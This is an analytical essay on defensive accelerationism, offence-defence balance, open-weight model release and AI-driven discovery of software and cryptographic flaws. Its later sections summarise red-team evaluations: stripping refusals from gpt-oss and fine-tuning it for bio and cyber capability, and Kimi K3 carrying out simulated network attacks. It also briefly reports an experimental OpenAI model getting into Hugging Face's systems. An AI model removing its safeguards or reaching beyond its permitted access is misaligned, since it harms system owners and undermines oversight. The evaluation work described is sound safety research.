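Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the cost of training the best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains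 traces of uranium.

Toner therefore wants people to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between when it becomes clear what a dangerous capability will be and when it is widely available. During the buffer, governments and companies could stockpile protective equipment, invest in vaccines and help power and water companies rework their security. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping their newest models private for a while, which she supports, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting dangerous capabilities.

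The buffer now looks short. Toner wrote of open models arriving "months or years" after the leading closed ones, and the gap is now about three months. That is long enough to update many phones, but not to replace the computers in a country's hospitals or build a vaccine factory. Forecasting is therefore more valuable than delay, because a good forecast lets people start preparing before anyone has built the model. Toner admits that she does not much like the world's chances if AI advances very fast. She also says that her argument covers only misuse, and that she is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that try to take over.

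Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more hostile to restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands depends on a single chokepoint, which governments could maintain only by controlling open-weight models and eventually ordinary paid access. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. For biological attacks, that could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They concede that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate and that the American government is bad at this. That is a serious weakness, because their plan might never be carried out, even if it is less oppressive than a ban.

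### Plurality

Plurality is less about danger than the other frameworks. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and the economist Glen Weyl set it out in their 2024 book *Plurality*, which they wrote with many volunteers and put in the public domain. They want technology that helps people cooperate across their differences, rather than replacing or isolating them. In 2015, for example, Taiwanese organisers used pol.is, the software that Buterin cites as "democratic" technology, to look for common ground on how to regulate Uber. Weyl also worked with Buterin on the formula behind Gitcoin Grants.

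Plurality needs openness, but mainly in the decision process, so that people can see how a decision came about and change it. A group could run pol.is without anyone publishing the weights of a frontier model. Plurality is also the only one of these frameworks that starts from the question of who decides, and its answer is the people affected. That works well for taxi rules. It would work less well for deciding whether a particular virus experiment is defensive, because most participants could not judge the facts and sharing all of them might be dangerous.

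| Framework | Does it need open AI models? | Does it need to slow anything down? | Who decides what is defensive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/acc (Buterin) | No, but it wants power widely spread and many defences open source | Usually not; a soft pause is the exception | Many independent builders, funders and communities |
| Differential technological development (Bostrom; Sandbrink and colleagues) | No | Yes, where that is possible | Governments, research funders and companies |
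| def/acc programme (Clifford) | No | No | The investor |
| Societal adaptation (Bernardi and colleagues) | No, but it makes them safer | Staged release of frontier models | Governments, developers and outside experts, threat by threat |
| Adaptation buffers (Toner) | No; leading models stay private at first | A limited delay before wide release | Whoever forecasts the threat, then many local defenders |
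| Resilience (Kapoor and Narayanan) | No, but it avoids lasting restrictions on them | Preferably not | Many public and private bodies |
| Plurality (Tang and Weyl) | No, but it needs an open process | No | The people affected |

### An AI that finds software flaws

An AI that finds security flaws in software, which is useful to owners and criminals alike, is a good test of all this.

Bostrom's scheme classifies an advance that helps attack and defence equally as neutral, unless a "responsible" country makes it. Then it counts as good, because it widens that country's lead over its enemies. The classification therefore depends, oddly, on which countries one already trusts. Entrepreneur First could sensibly fund a company that uses the AI for repairs, but that would not settle whether the model itself should be public.

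The history of fuzzers gives Kapoor and Narayanan's position some support. These tools throw huge numbers of strange inputs at a program until something breaks, and they find flaws on a scale no human could match. They have been freely available for years, including to criminals, yet they became core defensive tools, partly because the people who maintain a system have deeper access to it than outsiders do. However, Kapoor and Narayanan also recall a period in the internet's early growth when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

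Bernardi and colleagues put more weight on who gets the tool first. If the most advanced systems find and fix flaws faster than widely available ones can exploit them, defenders gain. Anthropic's Project Glasswing applies this idea by giving selected organisations early use of a powerful model to repair important software. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient. The model has to stay closed for as long as the head start lasts.

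Whether such a model favors defense or offense depends on whether the owners of vulnerable systems can repair them before attackers arrive, which varies from system to system and month to month. Suppose the model finds one flaw in a web browser that updates itself overnight and another in a hospital scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing the model that week would do little harm to the browser's users but might be terrible for the hospital. In practice, the company that holds the model decides when to release it and who gets it first, which is convenient but is the sort of central authority Buterin objects to.

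### Whether defence needs openness

Some defences work only because part of them is secret. Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium make roughly 80% of the world's synthetic DNA, and they check orders against a database of dangerous pathogens. Publishing more of the information behind this database would not make anyone safer. Nielsen points out that much of that information is public, and that such a list is also useful to someone choosing a weapon.

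Secrecy does not remove the danger, though, because a closed defence depends on trusting the people inside it. In 2001, letters containing anthrax sent to American politicians and journalists killed five people. The FBI concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on defence against anthrax and had helped with the investigation.

The SecureDNA collaboration has built a prototype that requires less trust. It uses encryption to check an order without revealing to the screening service what the customer is making. Nielsen describes proposals to keep the danger list private too, and to store encrypted records that investigators could open only with something like a search warrant. Such a system would limit everyone's power without publishing sensitive information, so even decentralisation does not always require openness.

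The case for openness is stronger when a defence would give its owner power over the people it protects. Nielsen discusses a speculative device that would detect germs around a person and adjust their immune system to fight them. It might end infectious disease, but whoever controlled it could harm everyone who wore it, so he thinks people may well want it to be open source and decentralised. Buterin combines defence with openness because of the same worry. This is a good reason for openness, but it is about power rather than how well a defence works. An air filter with a secret design cleans the air as well as an open one, and publishing a model's weights does not repair hospital computers.

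## Can defence be made to win?

Defensive accelerationism assumes that inventors can shift the advantage from attackers to defenders by choosing what to build. The plausibility of this assumption varies a good deal between disease, software and persuasion.

### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance, a term from military strategy, compares how much an attacker must invest to win with how much a defender must invest to stop it. If an invader has to spend three dollars to overcome every dollar its neighbour spends on fortifications, the balance favours defence, and the neighbour can be safe even if it is poorer.

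People now use the term more loosely. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other senses, including how tempting it is to attack, how much damage an attack does and how difficult one is to carry out. An attack can rank differently on each of these. One on a power grid, for example, might be very hard to carry out but devastating if it worked. The paper concludes that deciding which side is ahead is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push the balance towards defence either way. This suits d/acc, which depends on technology being able to move the balance but does not need defence to be winning already.

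Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked in 2019 how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations with weak cyber security, their answer was that extra investment tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and the developer search for them equally hard and independently, and the developer repairs every flaw it finds. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker has on average nine that the developer missed. If each finds half, the attacker has 25. At 90% the number falls back to nine, and at 99% it is about one. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each finds half the flaws, and helps the developer after that. Even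 at 99%, the attacker has about a 63% chance of holding at least one unrepaired flaw, so if one is enough to break in, the developer has to find very nearly all of them.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites Garfinkel and Dafoe's findings that the effect of investment varied widely between military technologies and that missiles probably favour the attacker. It suggests that some uses of AI may also favour the attacker. For example, a very capable model for predicting protein shapes might still fail to find a cure for a toxin designed by a weaker model.

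Spending on defence can also become less effective. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a mathematical model of cyber security, divides the benefit an attacker gets from one more unit of AI by the benefit a defender gets. A ratio below one means that defensive AI is the better investment. An attacker's AI both strengthens its attacks and makes the defender's AI less effective. The second effect is zero when the defender has no AI and grows as the defender buys more. A ratio that starts below one can therefore rise, so defenders who are ahead today may not stay ahead by buying more of the same AI.

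### Black balls

Bostrom considers a worse possibility in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which bring both benefits and harms. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. If so, continued invention will eventually make the ruin of civilisation extremely likely, unless people first become much better at policing individuals and cooperating between countries. Bostrom's best-known illustration is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb out of common materials, and no armour would protect a city.

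*Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), published two days after Buterin's first essay, argues that people have usually responded to dangerous technologies by finding ways to govern them, as they did with the ozone hole, and that worse threats have brought stronger responses. Nielsen sees d/acc as a way of strengthening that process. He finds it very sensible if there are no "recipes for ruin", but if there are some, he thinks it is a good start that leaves the main long-run question open.

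Nobody can look inside the urn, but whether a ball is black depends partly on the defences people have when they draw it. A cheap engineered virus might end civilisation if everyone breathes stale indoor air, but cause only a month of disruption if most buildings have clean air. So d/acc can reduce the number of black balls, though some, like the homemade nuclear bomb, would stay black whatever defences people built.

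### Sheep and wolves

In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin says defence should focus more on making likely victims harder to hurt, for instance with clean air and secure software, and less on finding and stopping attackers. He calls the first approach "armor the sheep" and the second "hunt down all the wolves".

He complains that people who discuss the vulnerable world hypothesis often assume that the only solution is one dominant power that watches everybody. If no such power exists, a country that builds the means to hunt threats abroad will alarm its rivals, who will build up their own forces. If one exists, a powerful AI could take over its surveillance system and use it to attack people.

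Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, agreed with much of Buterin's list of policy conclusions and disputed perhaps only this one. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) wrote that people should prefer to armour the sheep when they have the choice, but sometimes they don't. Societies hunt down murderers, for example, because giving everybody body armour would not be feasible. He wants to decide case by case whether to armour the sheep.

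Kokotajlo is right that armour is sometimes too expensive, but hunting works unusually well against murder. One murderer usually kills very few people, and the police can act after the crime because the prospect of prison deters many other potential murderers. By contrast, catching a group after its engineered virus has killed millions of people would help very little, and some of its members may not care about being caught. The hunters would have to find the group before it released the virus, which would require intrusive surveillance.

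Some ways of catching attackers are less intrusive. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, for example, means watching a small number of companies instead of the whole population. Buterin asks only that protection make up a larger share of defence, so he has no reason to object to such checks. Protection does not have to be perfect if there is an easy way to catch some attackers.

### Stopping a pandemic

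Buterin's most specific claims about how well armour could work concern airborne disease. A disease's R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If protective measures push that number below one, each round of infections tends to be smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out.

Buterin guesses that improving air quality could cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling infected people immediately to quarantine by a factor of 3, and a crude boost to the airways' immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these give a factor of 18, which he says would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles. The numbers are rough illustrations, and he thinks much larger reductions are possible in theory.

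Multiplying them assumes that each measure works as well on top of the others as it would alone. More importantly, it assumes that the measures are everywhere. A simple model, which is not Buterin's, shows how much this matters. Suppose the measures cover a share c of all transmission, and the rest happens in places or between people without any protection. Then the number of new infections per case is:

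R = R0 × [(1 − c) + c/18]

Measles has an R0 of around 15. With 90% coverage, R is still 2.25 and the outbreak grows. It dies out only if coverage exceeds about 99%. For a disease with an R0 of 3, roughly that of the first wave of Covid, about 71% is enough. If some of the measures fail, the factor of 18 shrinks and the coverage needed rises.

| Reduction where the measures apply | Coverage needed at R0 = 3 | At R0 = 6 | At R0 = 15 |
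|---|---|---|---|
| 18 times (all three measures) | 71% | 88% | 99% |
| 12 times (no immune boost) | 73% | 91% | Impossible |
| 4 times (clean air only) | 89% | Impossible | Impossible |

At an R0 of 3, coverage matters much more than the exact strength of the measures. Losing the immune boost raises the required coverage by only two percentage points. Against a disease as contagious as measles, the plan works only if every measure performs as hoped and almost everyone is covered.

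Experiments suggest that cleaning the air inside a room is the easier part. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues reported that five far-UVC lamps cut airborne bacteria by about 98% in a room-sized chamber with ordinary ventilation, far more than Buterin's factor of 4. They measured bacteria rather than illness in people, but a much older trial did measure illness. William Wells put ultraviolet lamps in some classrooms near Philadelphia, and when measles arrived in 1941, about one in seven of the susceptible children in those classrooms caught it, against more than half in classrooms without lamps. That reduction is close to a factor of 4.

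Later school trials did worse, possibly because the children also met outside the classroom, for instance on long bus journeys. If so, in the model's terms, the lamps worked but c was too low. A country that wants to reach 71% would probably have to equip buses, restaurants and a great many homes, where people spend most of their time.

Reducing R is useful even if it stays above one, because a slower outbreak gives people more time to make a vaccine. Early warning also gives them more time. The PCR tests used during Covid look for known genetic sequences, so Buterin wants sensors that can also detect new ones. That would make it harder for somebody to spread a virus around the world unnoticed.

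Buterin admits that his argument leaves out some threats, including mirror life. These hypothetical organisms would be made of mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules, and human immune systems might not recognise them. The calculation also treats the virus as fixed, but someone could design one that has a very high R0 or spreads by a route other than air.

### Software without bugs

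Buterin is even more optimistic about computer security. He thinks defence will eventually be strongly favoured, whereas many security professionals think software will always have holes and the best anyone can do is repair them quickly. In his view, if only an attacker has a superb AI for finding bugs, the attacker will find many. But if everybody has such AIs, software makers will routinely run them on each new version and find all the bugs before release, leaving none for attackers.

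This is the top end of the calculation for the program with 100 flaws, which leaves out some of the developer's advantages. The developer has the source code, can search it before the attacker has seen the program, and can use an AI to prove mathematically that important parts behave as intended. Buterin also points to the spread of sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer so that one bug does less harm. His numerical evidence is weaker. He had an AI research tool compile a chart of falling bug rates, but it covers code written with the best security techniques, and most code is not written that way.

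He makes two exceptions. Some flaws come from the difficulty of specifying what people want, and companies will keep accepting bugs in software that does not affect security. He argues that neither exception covers systems that keep people alive, but the first may cover more than he thinks. A hospital's records system can have no bugs and still let in a criminal who has tricked a nurse into giving away a password, since the system is meant to let in anybody with that password.

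AI has become good at finding flaws. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automatic security systems. The systems found 54 of the flaws DARPA had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. By 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in a very wide range of real software on its own, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. This supports Buterin's claim that machines can search code this thoroughly, which is the part of his argument that sceptics would once have doubted most.

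Whether attackers or defenders will benefit from AI in the near term is unsettled, because the world runs on software that people have already released. In August 2026 a group of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic published a letter saying that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had accumulated for years (*OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, Insurance Journal, 2026). They urged everybody to act during the "defenders' window", and expected AI to carry out more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the following months. Companies that sell the models have an interest in saying that defenders should use them, but by calling the opportunity a window, the signatories concede that it may close.

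A repair also protects nobody until somebody installs it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* stresses that the good news about high investment depends on companies actually investing. The companies that have started paying for experimental AI defences are mostly not the ones with old equipment and no security staff. Even capable organisations can be slow. After its experimental model got into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

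When attacks are cheap, as AI tends to make them, responding quickly may be worth more than finding flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare a defender that can spend extra money only on finding flaws with one that can also spend it on removing intruders faster. When attacks are very cheap, the second defender does best by putting all the extra money into response. This cuts intruders' expected time inside the system from 0.79 to 0.30, in the model's units, and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. When attacks cost twice as much, the second defender does best by spending on both, and intruders get in 58% of the time against either defender. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest a different aim from Buterin's. For some time at least, a good defender may be one that recovers quickly from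 break-ins rather than one that prevents them all.

### The cryptography announcements of December 2026

Software can also be insecure without containing any bugs. A program may carry out an encryption method perfectly and still protect nothing if the mathematics behind the method is weak. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found such weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses had always existed. Checking code before release would not have removed them.

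The companies had told the American government first, and they withheld their methods. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusing week before the statement. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for encryption upgrades to speed up immediately, but on the same day it and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Officials did not name the affected algorithms.

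The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rest on different mathematics. American standards for these already existed, because cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers, which would break many of the older methods. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses do not affect the standards. They had planned to switch their own systems several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. If two of the richest technology companies need months, hospitals and water companies will probably need years. Switching also does not protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored, if they were encrypted with a weak method.

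The new methods may also have weaknesses. In July Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. On 30 November it reported a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves, though independent cryptographers told reporters that the attack was not practical. Cryptographers come to trust a method by trying to break it, so these attacks are partly good news, but they also mean that nobody should assume the move to these methods will be the last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, a weekly newsletter on AI, warns that AI will break things in ways people had not considered.

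D/acc is unusually exposed to this. Buterin's plans use zero-knowledge proofs throughout, from digital passports to the shared air readings in his 2042 story. Many of these proofs rely on elliptic curves, mathematical objects on which certain calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse. On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, warned that one such system was vulnerable to attacks from today's computers. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that privacy applications such as Tornado Cash use this system, and that the foundation urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. The foundation said the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. Someone who breaks the mathematics under a zero-knowledge proof can forge one, so a digital passport system built this way could accept made-up people.

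Buterin went further than the foundation on the same day. Ethereum's validators, the computers that confirm its transactions, sign their work with a different curve, which he wrote was "no longer comfortably safe" and that a government might be able to break. He was relying on unverified rumours, as Halvorsen (2026) notes in *Buterin Says Ethereum Validator Crypto Is No Longer Comfortably Safe*. Ethereum's developers have now reworked their plans around hash functions, which scramble data into short fingerprints and do not depend on elliptic curves. Zero-knowledge proofs can use hash functions too, so this kind of defence can survive, but only with a great deal of rebuilding.

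The episode supports d/acc because defenders had a remedy ready and heard about the danger before any known attack. The way they heard is awkward for d/acc, because the two companies and the government that told them withheld the details, and Ethereum's developers had to plan around rumours.

### A personal AI adviser

Persuasion is the hardest threat to defend against. Very capable AI might convince people to hand over money, vote a certain way or stop worrying about AI. No filter can protect people from a good argument, and any tool that blocks bad arguments gives power to whoever decides which ones are bad.

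To guard against superhuman persuasion, Buterin wants people to get their information from many separate places, so that nobody can reach everyone by controlling one of them. He thinks the internet is already fragmenting in this way. He also wants everybody to have an AI that runs on their own device and is explicitly loyal to them, so that a superhuman persuader would face a person helped by an analyser only slightly less capable than itself. He cites a Taiwanese app, Message Checker, which scans messages on the user's phone, and notes that people will buy protection against scams, which could fund further work.

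An adviser only has to notice that a message is manipulative or that a link leads to a false website, not win every argument. Noticing this is often easier than writing the message. An adviser that runs on the user's own device also answers the worry about who decides, but only if the user can tell that the AI is loyal. In Kokotajlo's scenario, nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

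Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, objects that defences arrive too late. Under Kokotajlo's post, he asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, the delusions that some people develop during long conversations with chatbots. If defensive AI always stays ahead of destructive AI, he argued, somebody should have built it before the first cases. He added that even after Covid, governments had not shut down gain-of-function research, let alone paid for fast defences in advance.

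Yudkowsky had not yet read Buterin's essay and was addressing a more general hope. Still, his objection applies, because he questions whether anybody will bother with a defence, and Buterin shows only that one is possible. The psychosis example illustrates this well. A chatbot that challenges delusions is no harder to build than one that encourages them, but few people saw the problem coming, and the people who most needed such an adviser were the least likely to look for one.

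Post-quantum cryptography is a counterexample to part of Yudkowsky's objection. Cryptographers designed, tested and standardised a defence before anyone had a quantum computer large enough to make it necessary. They had advantages that other defenders often lack, including a precise prediction of the attack and decades of warning. Even so, most organisations had not switched to it when a different threat arrived. The objection is therefore too strong about inventing defences but roughly right about installing them.

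Buterin partly accepts this. He says it would be very difficult to get everyone using such tools quickly, and proposes starting with politicians, civil servants and programmers at important companies. Many of the people he knows in these groups already consult several AIs. This target is more achievable, but it protects the rest of the public only indirectly and leaves a small group better defended than everyone else, which d/acc was supposed to avoid.

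### Who pays

A defence that works may still not get built, because most of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it. A restaurant that installs ultraviolet lamps protects its customers and everyone they would have infected, but those other people won't pay the restaurant. Economists call something a public good if it benefits people whether or not they pay for it, and markets usually provide too little of such goods.

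Nielsen considers whether defence can be made to win the fundamental question that d/acc leaves open. Buterin hopes that developers will choose to build protective things, but Nielsen thinks this largely appeals to their values when the problem is their incentives. He asks how to change the market, perhaps with something like a carbon price, or a tax in response to harms caused by AI. His example of weak incentives is the makers of Covid vaccines, who kept almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit, presumably because more companies would then prepare for the next pandemic.

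Openness makes this harder. Buterin acknowledges that avoiding central points of control rules out many ordinary business models, since a company that publishes its vaccine recipe cannot easily charge for it. The leading projects in vaccines, brain-computer interfaces and several other d/acc fields are proprietary. He therefore wants better ways of funding public goods, and has helped design several.

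Quadratic funding, the method behind Gitcoin Grants, adds money from a central pool to people's donations. The formula takes the square root of each donation, adds the roots together and squares the total. A project is due $10,000 if 100 people give it $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100, so broad support counts for much more than a rich supporter. Organisers scale the amounts down when the pool is too small. Buterin reports the common criticism that the method becomes a popularity contest, in which projects spend their time campaigning and nobody votes for the obscure piece of software that a thousand other programs depend on.

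On Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, a small group of experts rewards projects that have already proved useful. This reduces campaigning but favours people who know the experts.

Buterin's latest attempt, deep funding, starts from the finding that people are bad at judging large quantities. In one study, they offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Deep funding asks each juror a few narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Anyone can submit an AI model that predicts the answers to all the other questions, and the system combines the models in the proportions that best match the jurors' answers. This could direct money to the obscure software that quadratic funding misses. It would be worse at rewarding a defence that prevents a disaster, because jurors cannot easily compare projects by things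 that never happened.

All three methods divide up money that someone has already given, without settling who should give it. Cleaning the air in most of a country's buildings would cost far more than any pool that Ethereum's supporters have raised. Buterin also proposes making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would bring in new money by giving owners a reason to pay for security. The threat of lawsuits would work well on a cloud computing company but badly on a hospital that cannot afford to replace its computers.

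Governments paid for much of the defence against Covid, and they are the most likely source of money on this scale. So far d/acc has relied instead on donations from people who made money from cryptocurrency. Their wealth depends on some of the same mathematics as the defences it funds, and the price of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply in the same week that the NSA told everyone to replace their encryption quickly.

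## Does open release help defenders?

Publishing a model's weights is one way to equip defenders who have little money. Many supporters of open models also argue that wide access to strong models helps defenders more than attackers. If they are right, anyone who wants the defences in Buterin's plans should usually welcome an open release.

Supporters of open release argue that defenders are numerous and mostly poor, so they will get strong tools only if the tools are cheap. They add that defenders can run an open model on their own machines and inspect it, and that nobody can take it away from them, whereas a company or government can cut off access to a closed model.

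### Cheap tools and scarce staff

Defenders are numerous, and many are poor. Much of the world's software contains open-source components, often maintained by volunteers. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, only organisations with large budgets used to be able to afford the best security tools, and maintainers had to manage without them. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

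Open models are also cheaper. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of a long simulated attack on a company network. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

However, criminals can pay those prices for an attack too. Finding flaws cheaply helps defenders most if they have trouble finding flaws, but many have more trouble repairing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company searched open-source code with its strongest model in spring 2026, and several maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write the repairs. Attackers don't have this problem, because they have nothing to repair. AI models can write repairs as well,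 but somebody still has to check them and users have to install them.

### Private use, inspection and permanence

The strongest of the three steps is private use, especially for an organisation under attack, whose records can include passwords.

The ability to inspect an open model is a limited advantage for defenders. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) agree in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that access to weights lets outside researchers and journalists examine a model more deeply. But to find out where a model's biases came from, or whether it was trained on the answers to a test, researchers also need the training data, which most companies keep private. Few hospitals would inspect a model themselves, so most would rely on others to do it.

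Access to a closed model can be withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company suspended both models for every customer, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Any security team that relied on either model lost access to it through no fault of its own. A government order could not remove a copy of an open model that the team had already downloaded.

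But no order could remove a criminal's copy either. Closed providers can ban criminals they catch, so revocable access is worse for some attackers as well as for honest customers. All three steps give defenders good reasons to want open models, but they don't show that defenders gain more than attackers. That depends on what attackers could already do without the release.

### Where marginal risk comes from

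The paper by Kapoor and colleagues is the origin of marginal risk as the standard test for open models. Its 25 authors came mostly from universities, but some worked for organisations with an interest in openness, including Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face. They argued that researchers kept disagreeing about open models because they were answering different parts of the question, and proposed six steps for a complete answer:

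1. Name the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of seven earlier studies of misuse did not complete all of these steps. Their findings may still be correct, but on their own they could not show that open models had made anything worse.

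Kapoor and colleagues then assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases and reached different conclusions. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models this way, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let people without any skill make images of a particular person, and some of the models run on a phone.

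The reassuring verdict on software rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the offence-defence balance would not change dramatically as models improved. The first assumption is awkward for advocates of open release, since publishing the best model gives it to attackers as well as defenders.

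They also warned that their framework cannot settle whether to publish a model. It provides no way to weigh the benefits against the added risk, and it covers only dangers that people have already thought of.

### Testing the worst case

Before publishing a model, developers have usually reported how often it refuses dangerous requests, although anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. In August 2025, OpenAI ran a harder test before it published its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker with technical skill and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

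The researchers first removed the model's refusals almost entirely, with little loss of general ability. They then trained versions of it to be as capable as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and at breaking into computer systems. They compared these versions with three Chinese open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" risk level.

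In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It was good at answering written questions but was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above a version of DeepSeek's R1 that could also browse the web. In cyber security it did worse than o3. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model might slightly increase what people could do with open models in biology, and released it.

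OpenAI was judging its own product, which is a reason for some scepticism. However, the researchers strengthened gpt-oss, and not its open-weight rivals, for the biology tests, so the comparison probably overstated what the release added.

A result like this also goes out of date quickly. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. One test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at this kind of work. The leading American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test involving 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, the American models ran their own code on the target for an average of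 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody gave it a way in. The simulated network had no alarms and no staff watching it, so a well-run company would be harder to attack. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting any of this, even though no one had yet removed them.

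Whether Kimi K3's marginal risk was high depends on which models it is compared with. It was well behind the best closed models, but those came with monitoring, and the institutes had switched off some of the American models' safeguards for the test. It was clearly more capable than the models criminals could already download. The best closed model is a sensible baseline only if attackers can use it.

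The biology evidence from 2026 is thinner. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, but less often than other Chinese models. The test measured whether the model would answer, not whether its answers were correct. That measure matters less once people can run the model themselves and remove its refusals.

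Not all governments require such tests before release. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly did not cover open models as of August 2026.

### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

Filtering a model's training data lasts longer than teaching the model to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much longer it lasts, using biology as the test case.

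The researchers listed terms that tend to appear in documents about biological threats and flagged every training document containing at least two of them. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8 to 9% of the total. A less strict version, used for the last stage of training, ran the flagged documents through a small AI classifier and kept those it judged harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

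O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, some on the filtered text and others on everything. The filtered models did much worse on a multiple-choice test about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, but no worse on general knowledge. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. A few hundred steps were enough to undo earlier safeguards, which developers add after training.

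The models had only 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore helps most against people who don't know what to look for, and less against someone who has already found the right papers and wants help understanding them.

Removing only some of the biology data from training seems to do very little to reduce a model's biology ability. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found the model about as good at biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way.

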